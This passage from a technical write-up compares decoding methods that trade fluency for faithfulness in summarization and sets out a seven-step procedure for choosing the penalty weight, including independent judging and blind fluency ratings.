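| Conditional PMI, van der Poel and colleagues | Prediction without the source | FactCC: 0.232 → 0.227 | – | No |
| Context-aware decoding, Harary and colleagues | Prediction without the source | MiniCheck: 66.7 → 70.1 | MAUVE: 91.4 → 90.8 | By MAUVE only |
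| Confident decoding, Tian and colleagues | Attention and a simple language model | Rated faithful: 79.6% → 86.8% | Rated fluent: 93.6% → 94.6% | Yes, by people |
| PINOCCHIO, King and colleagues | Confidence, attention and common words | Consistency: about 4.06 → 4.19 | Rating: 4.79 → 4.65 | Yes, by people |
| OPERA, Huang, Dong and colleagues | Attention to one earlier token | Captions with an absent object: 48.8% → 44.6% | Rating: 8.95 → 8.93 | By GPT-4 only |
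| Lookahead, Wan and colleagues | Score of the completed summary | No factual error: 43.5% → 56.5% | – | No |
| PrefixNLI with an 8B model, Harary and colleagues | Entailment of the prefix | MiniCheck: 81.5 → 87.0 | MAUVE: 91.3 → 91.3 | By MAUVE only |

People rated fluency in three of these studies, two of which tested table descriptions. Of the methods here, only PINOCCHIO has human fluency ratings for summaries, and it uses bans instead of a finite penalty. The confident-decoding row also includes a change in training, which accounted for most of that method's gain.

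### Choosing the penalty weight

Harary and colleagues tried eight values of $\lambda$, from 1 to 15, on 500 articles and kept 5 because it gave the most faithful summaries. That rule ignores what the last bit of faithfulness costs. A fuller procedure would be:

1. Set aside documents that played no part in training the summarizer or the penalty. Summarize them at widely spaced weights, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with everything else fixed. The run at zero must use the same beam size and the same rescaling of probabilities as the others.
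2. Find the summaries that differ from the run at zero. Only these need new ratings, but the reported averages should include the unchanged ones.
3. Ask people to rate fluency without seeing the source, so that a false detail doesn't affect the score. Detecting a fall from 95% fluent to 90% takes about 430 ratings per weight if each weight has its own documents, and usually fewer if all the weights share them.
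4. List the main facts of each article in advance and count how many each summary leaves out. Count refusals and stock sentences separately, and keep those documents in every comparison. Otherwise refusals can inflate the gain, as they did for PINOCCHIO.
5. Grade faithfulness with a judge that had no role in the penalty, its training data or its tuning. Check a sample of the verdicts against human ones, including summaries that paraphrase heavily, and report how much each setting copies.
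6. Plot faithfulness against rated fluency, with one point per weight, and discard any weight that another beats on both. In Xiao and Wang's table descriptions, $\lambda=20$ came out less fluent and less faithful than $\lambda=10$, so it would go.
7. Of the weights that remain, take the smallest one beyond which the gain in faithfulness is no larger than the margin of error, provided that the losses of fluency and facts are acceptable for the intended use. Then test that weight once on new documents, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.
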